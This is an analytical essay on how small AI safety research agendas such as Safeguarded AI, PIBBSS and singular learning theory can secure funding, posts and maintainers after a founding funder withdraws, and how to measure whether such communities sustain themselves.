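Having several funders protects a community only if they can make different decisions. Arkose, a nonprofit that encouraged experienced machine learning professionals to work on AI safety, spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. Of these, 78% said that their first call had sped up their involvement. Arkose applied to all the major funders in its area and several minor ones, but got little or no feedback and closed for lack of money. The funders may have been right not to support it, since the 78% figure is self-reported.

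A fund with many donors can also depend on one administrator. The AI Safety Fund had more than $10 million from four AI companies and several philanthropists, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. In June 2025 the Meridian Institute, which managed the fund, announced that it was winding down, so the fund needed a new manager even though its donors still had money.

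Some organisations cap the share of their income that comes from one source. Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees want it to provide only a minority of their income. A strict cap can magnify the loss of other funding. Suppose an organisation has $1 million a year and takes half of it from Coefficient Giving, the most its cap allows. If another donor withdraws $200,000, the organisation's other income falls to $300,000, and the cap then lets it accept only $300,000 from Coefficient Giving. Its budget falls by 40%, to $600,000, although the donor withdrew only 20%. The organisation would do better to treat the cap as a long-term aim and suspend it in an emergency.

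The shortage of people who can judge grants also limits how much new money helps. A rich donor without a qualified adviser does little for an unpopular agenda. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving staff member wrote in May 2026 that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. Some good organisations wait for funding because nobody has time to investigate them, and others because they want money from other funders, which is scarcer.

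An AI safety organisation can avoid depending on one funder. FAR.AI, which researches a range of safety problems, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 from supporters including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The range of its work gives funders different reasons to support it, an advantage that an organisation pursuing one speculative theory lacks.

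For a small agenda, one extra funder who understands the research may be more useful than several who don't. In the community of 40, a funder with a 10% share pays $400,000 a year and barely changes the concentration figure. But if its staff have read the proposals and met the researchers, it could decide on a larger grant in weeks, while a new funder would first have to learn the subject.

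## Securing posts and income after the programme ends

A second funder is easiest to bring in while the founding funder is still paying. In the community of 40, the founding funder pays 32 researchers a total of $3.2 million a year, and others have to replace as much of that as possible by its last payment. Universities, other grant programmes and customers can each take over a part, but each will also change what the researchers work on.

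### A timetable for the handover

How much notice researchers need before the programme ends depends on how long other funders take to decide. The Alignment Project, an international fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), launched in July 2025. It awarded its first grants about seven months later, on 20 February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). Applying twice to a fund like this would therefore take at least 14 months.

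Most funding applications fail. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications for 60 awards, a success rate of about 7.5%. At those odds, someone who made three independent applications would have only a 21% chance of winning at least one award. Experienced researchers should do better than the average applicant, but a year's notice is still too short for most of them.

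Small grants can come faster. UK AISI planned to decide on applications to its Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000, eight to ten weeks after an applicant's first form. But UK AISI's *Grants* says that the institute normally pays monthly in arrears, once the researchers have reported on their milestones. A small organisation therefore needs savings to cover the first salaries.

The timetable below is for a programme that makes its last payment in December 2029.

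| Months left | Date | What the founding funder does |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | December 2026 | Tells all grantees the end date and publishes it with the reason |
| 30 | June 2027 | Renews grants for different lengths, so that they do not all end together |
| 24 | December 2027 | Brings in a second funder, which starts with a small share |
| 18 | June 2028 | Lists who still has no income after the end, and chooses new owners for shared tools |
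| 12 | December 2028 | Awards final grants |
| 6 | June 2029 | Hands over software, data and accounts, while the people who built them are still there to help |
| 0 | December 2029 | Makes the last payment |

Along with the reason, the founding funder can give each grantee a written assessment of their work to show to other funders.

If the 32 grants end at different times, the organiser can find out early whether other funders are interested. For example, 11 could end a year before the programme does, 11 six months before, and ten with the programme. If most people in the first group find no new funding, the organiser still has a year to change the plan. The first grants to end should be those of people with secure university jobs, and doctoral students should have funding until they finish.

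The second funder should help review the work, and it may bring new rules. For example, the conditions of Dovetail's ARIA grant limit its 2026 programme to fellows who live in the UK.

Final grants achieve little if the funder divides them equally. Split among the 32 researchers, $1 million would give each $31,250, which is less than four months' funding. The same money could pay half the cost of ten researchers for two years, on condition that someone else pays the other half. That condition favours people whose work is already popular, so the funder should keep some of the money for the agenda's original question and, as MacArthur did, for shared tools and other resources the whole community relies on.

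### University posts

A professor can work on an agenda for decades and train students in it, but permanent posts are hard to create. PrincInt and the Fields Institute have instead advertised two-year posts in Toronto. The salary is 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year, according to the Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI*. Candidates need a doctorate in mathematics, statistics, physics, computer science or neuroscience. Those appointed will have mentors from both mathematics and AI safety.

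These posts last eight times as long as a PIBBSS fellowship, which is long enough for a first substantial result. But the Fields Institute made them conditional on funding for the programme, so they depend on the same kind of fundraising as the fellowship. Universities often advertise permanent jobs about a year before they start, so a postholder who wants to avoid a gap between jobs may have to apply with only one year's work to show.

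The advertised topics all concern the mathematics of neural networks. One of them, the geometry of the learning landscape, is close to singular learning theory, so the posts could suit people who want to continue the work Timaeus began. The list has nothing on ecosystems or markets, although candidates may interpret the topics broadly. The posts therefore support PIBBSS's more mathematical work better than its original idea of learning from nature and society.

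Universities reward publication, so a fellow who wants a job in a mathematics department needs theorems that other mathematicians admire. An elegant result about an idealised network may help more than a messy one about a real system, even if the messy result matters more for safety.

A founding funder can sometimes get a longer commitment from a university by agreeing on how to split the salary before anyone is hired. For example, the funder might pay all of a $100,000 annual salary for two years and half of it for the next two, with the university paying all of it after that. The funder would spend $300,000 on a post that could last for decades. The university will agree only if it wants the subject anyway, and this is the main difficulty for an unpopular agenda.

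Supporting someone who already has a professorship may be easier. The Cooperative AI Foundation granted the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer $500,000 for 2021 to 2025 to set up a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. He still directed the laboratory in 2026. His job at the university does not depend on the foundation, though his students and staff may still need grants.

### The Alignment Journal

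Few alignment venues offer formal publication. *An Alignment Journal features and policies* points out that workshop papers do little for a career, and that work posted online rarely gets deep expert review unless it is very popular. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay are leading an effort to set up a peer-reviewed alternative, the Alignment Journal. They began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

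*The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope* lists Kosoy and Murfet among the journal's senior editors, so papers on the learning-theoretic agenda and singular learning theory should get reviewers who understand them. The editors also want negative results, including refutations of published work and attempts at formal theories that failed for a clear reason. Such results are especially valuable for an unpopular agenda, because its supporters have little incentive to publish its failures.

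The journal's scope favours theory. A paper has to make a claim that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared. If a paper reports findings from inside a model but makes no formal claim about what such findings can establish, the editors will decline it without review. For now they are also unlikely to review work on governance, so Gabriel Weil's proposal on liability for AI disasters would probably have to go elsewhere. Ammann wanted PIBBSS's researchers to test more of their ideas by experiment, but those who want to publish in the journal have a reason to put theory first.

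A new journal has no reputation with hiring committees, and a young researcher who publishes in it cannot publish the same paper in a better-known journal. But the editors accept much fuller versions of conference papers, so an author can get credit from an established conference first.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the journal's first year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added a smaller sum. PrincInt is the journal's legal and financial sponsor until the journal becomes independent. Problems at PrincInt could harm the PIBBSS fellowship, the Toronto posts and the journal at the same time.

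A small agenda can start with a simpler venue. *Proceedings of ILIAD* describes an earlier one whose editors accepted manuscripts in any format, aimed to finish reviews within two months, and made sure that accepted papers would appear in Google Scholar.

### A foundation for one agenda

The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. It began in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, a nonprofit funder, according to the foundation's job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer* (2026). It is close to an endowed body for a single agenda, but it has no true endowment, which would be invested so that the returns could fund the work indefinitely.

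Macroscopic pays the Cooperative AI Foundation in instalments. The foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* records $3.0 million for that year, nearly all of the foundation's income, as part of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million. The foundation keeps its reserves in cash, and the Charity Commission's *Financial history Cooperative AI Foundation* shows no investment income for 2024.

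The foundation spent £1.73 million in 2024. If an endowment could safely pay out 4% a year, the foundation would need about £43 million to cover that spending indefinitely. The original $15 million, or about £11.5 million, would provide only £460,000 a year. Endowing an agenda therefore takes roughly 25 times its yearly budget, or $100 million for the community of 40.

The foundation had no endowment but was in a strong financial position, with £2.72 million in reserves at the end of 2024, enough for about 19 months at that year's rate of spending. It had more trouble finding research to fund. It received just over 350 grant applications in 2024 and funded three, worth £657,000, with two more under revision. Most of the others were presumably too weak or too far from the agenda, since the foundation later made its guidelines more specific and added a first application stage to save applicants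 work.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's doctoral fellowships are a cheaper way to build up the field. Many fellows already have a place at a university, so the foundation can influence the subject of a doctorate without paying for all of it. It chose 16 fellows from 150 applicants for the first cohort and fully funded eight of them. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) introduces 14 more, chosen from 240 applicants. The best fellows, called scholars, receive up to $40,000 a year for living expenses for up to three years. But the foundation describes the 2026 scholars as the top 1% of applicants, which would be only two or three people.

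In June 2026 the foundation and three other funders, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, launched a call worth up to $10 million, more than three times Macroscopic's payment for 2024. The call, announced in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), is for research on the risks of large numbers of AI agents interacting when different organisations deploy them. Researchers could propose test environments, studies of how networks of agents fail, ways to make agents' identities and reputations reliable, or methods of monitoring agents.

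These topics cover only part of the foundation's agenda. The call is about safety among AI agents, while the foundation also wants AI to help people cooperate on problems such as war and climate change. A broader group of funders usually changes an agenda by paying for the part that addresses a problem they already recognise, which draws researchers towards that part.

The foundation is now expanding. Fernández Ashman (2026) announced in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that Brigit Goebelbecker, who had worked on strategy at AISI, would become its first chief executive in October 2026. Five years after it started, the foundation has partners for one large call, but it has not yet had to operate without Macroscopic.

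### Larger public calls

The Alignment Project is a possible next funder for researchers leaving a smaller programme. It launched with over £15 million and grew to £27 million, of which OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Later accounts put the fund at £30 million, which may be the same sum rounded up. Its grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and if it spent the whole £27 million on the first 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000. That would support one researcher at $100,000 a year for almost six years, or three researchers for almost two.

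A newcomer from a small agenda has to compete with a broad range of researchers, in front of reviewers who may never have heard of the agenda. The winners include Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems, and Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who are trying to make the results of AI training more predictable.

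AISI judged the first applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, how easily others could act on the results, and the team's ability. It then helped the 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans, including their account of how the work would make a difference. A category theorist from Safeguarded AI could do well by explaining what a theorem lets an AI developer do. A researcher still working out the right question would find these criteria much harder to meet. Researchers who depend on broad calls will therefore tend to choose projects whose results outsiders can recognise.

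The calls are also unreliable. In February 2026, AISI announced that the next round would open that summer. Its website now lists applications as closed and a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants (UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*). AISI has not explained why its plans changed, though Irving and two colleagues left for Resolution in June. A grantee who had planned to apply that summer would have needed another source of income at short notice, so an organiser should rely only on calls that are already open.

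The fund's long list of backers offers less protection than it seems to. ARIA is one of them, so a Safeguarded AI researcher who moved to the Alignment Project would still depend partly on ARIA. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also back the fund. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* defends exploratory research as a kind of insurance, much as Kidd did, and states that OpenAI's money does not influence which projects AISI selects. But OpenAI could still decide not to give again.

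Private donors may depend on the same companies. Macroscopic invested early in Anthropic, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. The Next Web reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If the value of AI companies fell sharply, a community could lose both its old funder and the replacement at once.

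### Customers

Sales can support a team for years without a funder's approval. Verified software for security is the most promising product among the cases here, because many organisations already pay to protect their systems. ARIA hopes that sales by Safeguarded AI's application teams will attract investors and get the software into use. ARIA looks for applications that could eventually be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year to society or the economy.

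A benefit of that size does not guarantee an income. A hospital that avoids a cyberattack saves a lot of money, but it may still buy a cheaper product that has no proof. Customers also pay for finished products, so a company would rather work on a small program with a clear specification, such as a firewall, than on how to model a whole hospital. And it may keep its best methods secret.

The founding funder can protect some research by making it a condition of the final grant. If a company with sales of £2 million a year had to spend 10% of them on open research, it could employ about two researchers at the $100,000 per researcher used earlier. The condition would fund no research if the company made no sales.

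ARIA also expects AI companies to use its tools. When it explained the programme's change of direction, ARIA (2025) suggested that these companies could train their models on the toolkit's examples, because a proof checker is harder to fool than ordinary tests. The models would then get better at using the tools. But the toolkit will be free, so the companies could benefit from it without paying for its upkeep.

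### Who will maintain ARIA's toolkit

Safeguarded AI's modelling languages and proof-checking software will be open source or have a similarly permissive licence by default, so anyone may continue the work after the programme ends, though nobody is obliged to. As of May 2026, ARIA had not yet decided who would be responsible for maintenance, documentation, standards, governance and the contributor community.

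Maintaining a proof system takes more care than maintaining most software. A fault in the checker could let it accept a false proof, so somebody independent should review every change to it. If the maintainers change the meaning of a term in one of the languages, users may have to recheck every proof that relies on it. ARIA also wants large numbers of AI agents to work on the same models at once, so the maintainers will have to test this at scale as new AI systems appear. AI can do much of the programming, but people still have to decide what the languages should mean and which changes are worth the disruption.

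Suppose this takes five people at £160,000 a year each, including overheads, plus £200,000 a year for computing and outside reviews. That comes to £1 million a year, so five years would cost about 8% of the programme's £59 million. By May 2026, ARIA had allocated all the money for tools but still had some for applications, so it would have to use that or find new money.

An independent foundation is probably the best owner for the code. A company might favour its own customers, and a university group could lose its programmers whenever a grant ended. The foundation would need money for staff as well as legal control of the code, since having a foundation did not protect the original seL4 team. If ARIA paid for the first five years, the foundation would have time to find members. It would need 20 members paying £50,000 a year each to cover the £1 million annual cost.

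ARIA would have to choose the new maintainers by about February 2027 for them to work alongside the software teams for the teams' last six months, which leaves little time to arrange this. Before the teams leave, ARIA could ask the maintainers to repair a serious fault and release a new version without help.

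## Judging whether the community can sustain itself

A test repair can show whether new maintainers can look after a toolkit, but a whole community is harder to test. In the example community of 40, six people leave each year, so at least six a year would have to join with funding from someone other than the founding funder. An organiser can start checking this while the programme is running.

### Five tests

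| Test | How to collect the data | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of income from outside the founding funder | Ask each group for its yearly income by source, and trace money from pooled funds back to the donors | The founding funder may pay through another charity, or groups may count professors' ordinary salaries |
| Researchers who joined without programme money | List everyone who starts work on the agenda each year, and remove those the programme paid | Organisers may count people who only attended a workshop |
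| Papers by people the programme never paid | Search for papers that use the agenda's methods, and remove any with a paid author | Authors may add a citation or a new label to work they would have done anyway |
| Groups led by former participants | Ask participants whom they supervise and who pays | Many professors led a group before the programme began |
| Work continuing two years after support ended | Look up every participant 24 months after their last payment, and read their recent work | Organisers may trace only the successes, or widen the agenda until nearly everything counts |

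A community can pass the income test and still be fragile. If a new funder replaces the founding one and pays for everything, none of the income comes from the founding funder, but the community still depends on a single source. An organiser should therefore also report the largest current funder's share of income.

Two of the tests require a full list of the people the programme paid, including assistants and students. ARIA's public list of theory projects names the leaders but not everyone who works for them, so an outsider using it could mistake a paid assistant for an independent researcher. ARIA could count them accurately from its own records.

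Two programmes can also count the same person. Fernando Rosas, the PIBBSS affiliate, leads one of ARIA's theory projects at the University of Sussex. PIBBSS could reasonably list him as someone who found other funding and ARIA as a recruit to Safeguarded AI, even though AI safety gained only one researcher.

The projects that other organisations offer newcomers are an early and easily checked sign of outside interest. In December 2026, Garg collected the public project lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and sorted them by theme in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. An organiser could repeat this every year for one agenda, leaving out projects whose mentors the programme has paid. Otherwise, Vanessa Kosoy's projects at several fellowships could look like independent interest in the learning-theoretic agenda.

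All five tests depend on what counts as work on the agenda. One 2024 PIBBSS fellow, Shaun Raviv, spent the summer learning about AI safety so that he could write about it as a journalist. If he has since published articles on the subject, the fellowship helped him as intended, but he should not count as a researcher. Safeguarded AI has a bigger problem of this kind. If ARIA counts cybersecurity as part of the agenda, the programme may appear to have created a large community, even if hardly anyone still works on models of power grids. An organiser can avoid this by writing the definition before launch, with several examples of work that would and would not qualify.

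### Missing answers

Surveys of former participants tend to miss those who left the field. MATS supported 36 people in a four-month extension in 2024, and 18 of them responded to a survey roughly five months after it ended. Of those 18, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and 17% had no job. The share of all 36 working full-time on AI safety could be anywhere from 31% to 81%, depending on how many of the non-respondents were doing so.

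When MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025, only four people from that extension group replied, and all four reported working at an AI safety organisation. Some may have found jobs in the meantime, but people with good news are also more likely to respond. MATS treats the results as an upper limit on its impact.

Looking people up avoids some of this bias. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* used LinkedIn to trace more than 600 people who had taken part in AI safety fellowships. It covers only those who mention the fellowship on their profile, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it. An organiser with a complete list of participants can look up everyone and report how many they couldn't find.

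### The researchers a programme added

Suppose 100 people complete a programme and 30 of them are still working on the agenda two years later. If 20 of those 30 would have been working on it anyway, the programme added only 10 researchers. At PIBBSS's cost of about $30,000 per fellow, the programme would have spent $3 million, or $300,000 for each researcher it added. Dividing by all 30 gives $100,000 each, which makes the programme look three times as cost-effective as it was.

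The same correction applies to the size of the community. With 20 participants a year and 30% retention, the community in the earlier model levels off at 40 researchers. If two-thirds of them would have joined without the programme, the programme added about 13.

Nobody can observe what the 20 would have done without the programme, and selection makes the problem worse, because a programme that admits only the most committed applicants will have high retention even if it teaches them nothing. Asking alumni whether they would have changed field anyway helps only a little, because they may not know and have reason to be generous to an organisation that paid them. PIBBSS reported that Yevgeny Liokumovich's move to singular learning theory "may not have otherwise happened", which is plausible, but PIBBSS had an interest in the answer.

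A programme can also bring non-participants into the community. A doctoral student may learn the agenda from its free teaching materials, or from a professor who was once a fellow. Counting only participants would miss this student, so the evaluator also needs to know how the whole field changed.

### Following the applicants who just missed

The most practical comparison is with applicants who nearly got in. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS (2026) received about 2,200 applications, made about 120 offers and put 63 people on a waiting list. Those on the waiting list who never received a place would be a useful comparison group because they wanted to do the same work and had passed the same early stages.

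The comparison is fairest if selection near the cut-off is partly a matter of luck, and the evidence suggests that it is. In three earlier MATS cohorts, information from the applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A coding test helped applicants get in but did not predict how mentors would rate them. Similarly, BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* reports that 20% of the strongest participants in its AI safety course had received only a neutral rating when they applied, compared with 25% of everyone on the course. After checking a few rejected applications, BlueDot concluded that it had probably turned away some good people.

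Small programmes have too few participants to measure their effect on retention precisely. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 20% retention, an evaluator would need nearly 300 people in each group, or 15 cohorts of 20. About 35 in each group would be enough if the true figures were 30% and 5%. A programme the size of PIBBSS could therefore detect a very large effect within two cohorts, but would have to combine its data with other programmes' to detect a modest one.

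A comparison with near misses also measures the programme's effect only on borderline applicants. The strongest applicants might have joined the field without any help, or might have used the time to start a line of research that nobody else would have begun. If the rejected applicants join another fellowship, the comparison measures only how much better one programme is than the other. This second problem matters less for an unpopular agenda, because few other programmes teach it.

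A lottery would be more convincing. If 20 applicants seem equally good and 10 places remain, the organiser can tell applicants about the lottery in advance and then draw names. The winners and losers should differ only by chance. No AI safety training programme appears to have published a comparison with rejected applicants, so the programmes' claims about how many researchers they created rest mainly on surveys and the organisers' judgement.

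Several parts of the evaluation are much easier to arrange before launch. The organiser can list everyone already working on the agenda, record their papers and funding, and ask applicants for permission to look them up later. Applicants can also say what they will do if rejected. Their plans may change, but they will have described them before knowing the result.

### Comparing whole fields

An evaluator can judge whether a funding change helped or harmed a whole field by comparing that field with a similar one that the change did not affect. Near misses cannot show this. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) made this comparison for research on human embryonic stem cells.

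A laboratory in Wisconsin first isolated these cells in 1998. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed, because making new ones meant destroying embryos. States and private donors could still pay for research on new lines.

For each year, Furman and colleagues counted the papers that cited any of 16 important stem-cell papers, with separate counts for papers by American authors and papers by authors elsewhere. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Americans had also pioneered that field in 1998, but its methods were different and the policy did not affect it.

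Suppose American scientists publish as many follow-up papers as foreign ones in both subjects before the policy, but afterwards publish only 40% as many on stem cells and 80% as many on RNA interference. The RNA interference figure suggests that the American share would have fallen anyway, as research grew abroad. The estimated effect is 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5, so the policy halved American stem-cell research. Without the comparison, the loss would have looked like 60%.

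Furman and colleagues found that American output was about 59% lower than expected in 2002 and 2003, and 29% lower on average from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was no longer clearly below the foreign level. Researchers at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those elsewhere recovered only in part. Harvard, for example, opened a stem-cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006.

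Output had already fallen by 51% in 2001, although the policy came in August and a project usually takes at least six months to reach publication. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election had discouraged researchers. A founding funder that hints at leaving without giving a date could do similar damage.

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant effect of the same policy on the total amount of American research. US-based scientists wrote 34% of the 1,847 stem-cell papers it counted from 1999 to 2010, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference.

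The two results conflict less than they seem to. Vakili and colleagues also found an early lag, but very few papers appeared in those years, so the lag hardly affects a total for the whole period. Their count included all papers on the subject, even those that did not build on the 16 early ones. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the data could defend either conclusion, so an organiser has good reason to choose measures and dates before launch.

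Findings from Vakili and colleagues may also help explain how the field recovered. Five states, including California and Massachusetts, began funding the research in 2005 or 2006. From about 2007, the number of papers rose sharply in those states and fell in states that never funded the research. American scientists also worked more with colleagues in countries with few restrictions.

People building a community around an AI safety agenda should not count on a similar rescue. Stem cells were already one of the most exciting subjects in biology, many scientists opposed the policy, and rich universities could find other donors. The federal government had also never funded this research before 2001, so scientists lost money they had hoped for rather than existing income. Even so, this popular field needed about six years to recover, so an unpopular one that loses its main funder may not recover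 at all.

The hardest part of copying this method is choosing the comparison field. Furman and colleagues decided against using research on adult and animal stem cells as their main comparison because embryonic stem cell researchers could easily switch to it. Suppose two AI safety agendas have 20 researchers each, and a programme persuades five people to move from one to the other. The agendas now have 25 and 15, a difference of ten, although the programme's agenda gained only five and AI safety as a whole gained none. Guaranteed safe AI and agent foundations share researchers and funders, so neither is a good comparison for the other. An evaluator would do better with several small topics in mathematics or computer science that grew at a similar rate before the programme began.

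### Survival and safety

A community can sustain itself without making AI any safer. It might find a host university, publish in its own journal and train students even if no AI developer ever uses its results. It might even continue after its main idea has been refuted. Cold fusion researchers, for example, still hold their own conferences.

A programme can also do useful work and still fail most of the five tests. Suppose Safeguarded AI had built a careful model of a power grid and shown that no useful guarantee was possible, for reasons that apply to most other physical systems. Many researchers would then leave the agenda, but the programme would have answered an important question and saved others from spending years on it. Low retention is a bad sign only if people leave while the agenda still looks promising, so an evaluator should ask them why they left.

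Judging whether the research made AI safer needs different evidence. Before launch, the organiser can write down which result would count for the agenda and which would count against it. Later, someone from outside the community can check whether either result has appeared, whether other researchers have reproduced it, and whether any developer has changed how it trains or tests a model because of it. A change in a developer's practice is the most direct evidence, but it may take many years. It can also mislead, since a developer might adopt a method that is cheap and reassuring but does not work.

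### The three cases

The table applies the tests to the three main cases. "Not established" means that answering the question would require a proper count of people, papers or money.

| Test | Safeguarded AI | PIBBSS | Singular learning theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from outside the founding funder | ARIA pays for the programme; some researchers also have other funders, but their share is not established | Several later funders; its first, the Long-Term Future Fund, is closing; shares not established | Timaeus found several funders after its first grant, but Resolution began with only one |
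| Researchers who joined without programme money | Not established | Not established | At least one, Liokumovich, who came through PIBBSS; total not established |
| Papers by people never paid | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Groups led by former participants | Many leaders already had groups; new ones not established | At least one, Adam Shai's Simplex | Timaeus's founders now help lead Resolution; other groups not established |
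| Work continuing two years after support ended | Too early | Gabriel Weil still works on AI law; overall share not established | Too early at Resolution; not established for people Timaeus trained |
| Researchers added, measured against a comparison group | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Research has made AI safer | Not shown; the original idea is largely untested | Not shown | Not shown; the measurements work, but their value for safety is unproven |

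The evidence of lasting beyond a first funder is strongest for PIBBSS, because other donors have paid for several later fellowships. But its alumni have spread across many agendas, so the later funding is better evidence that the fellowship can last than that a community studying intelligence in nature and society can. Singular learning theory has a clearer community, with agreed methods, but many of its leading researchers now depend on one grant.

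Safeguarded AI is the hardest to judge. Some of its theory projects had closed by September 2026, so an evaluator can check by September 2028 whether those teams still work on world models and safety certificates. For most of the other teams, the evaluator will have to wait until late 2029, two years after the programme is due to end.

PIBBSS could now fill the largest gap in its evidence, because by September 2026 two years had passed since its first three fellowships ended. If each lookup took half an hour, one person could look up all 50 fellows in 25 hours and the 20 or so unsuccessful interviewees from 2022 in another ten.
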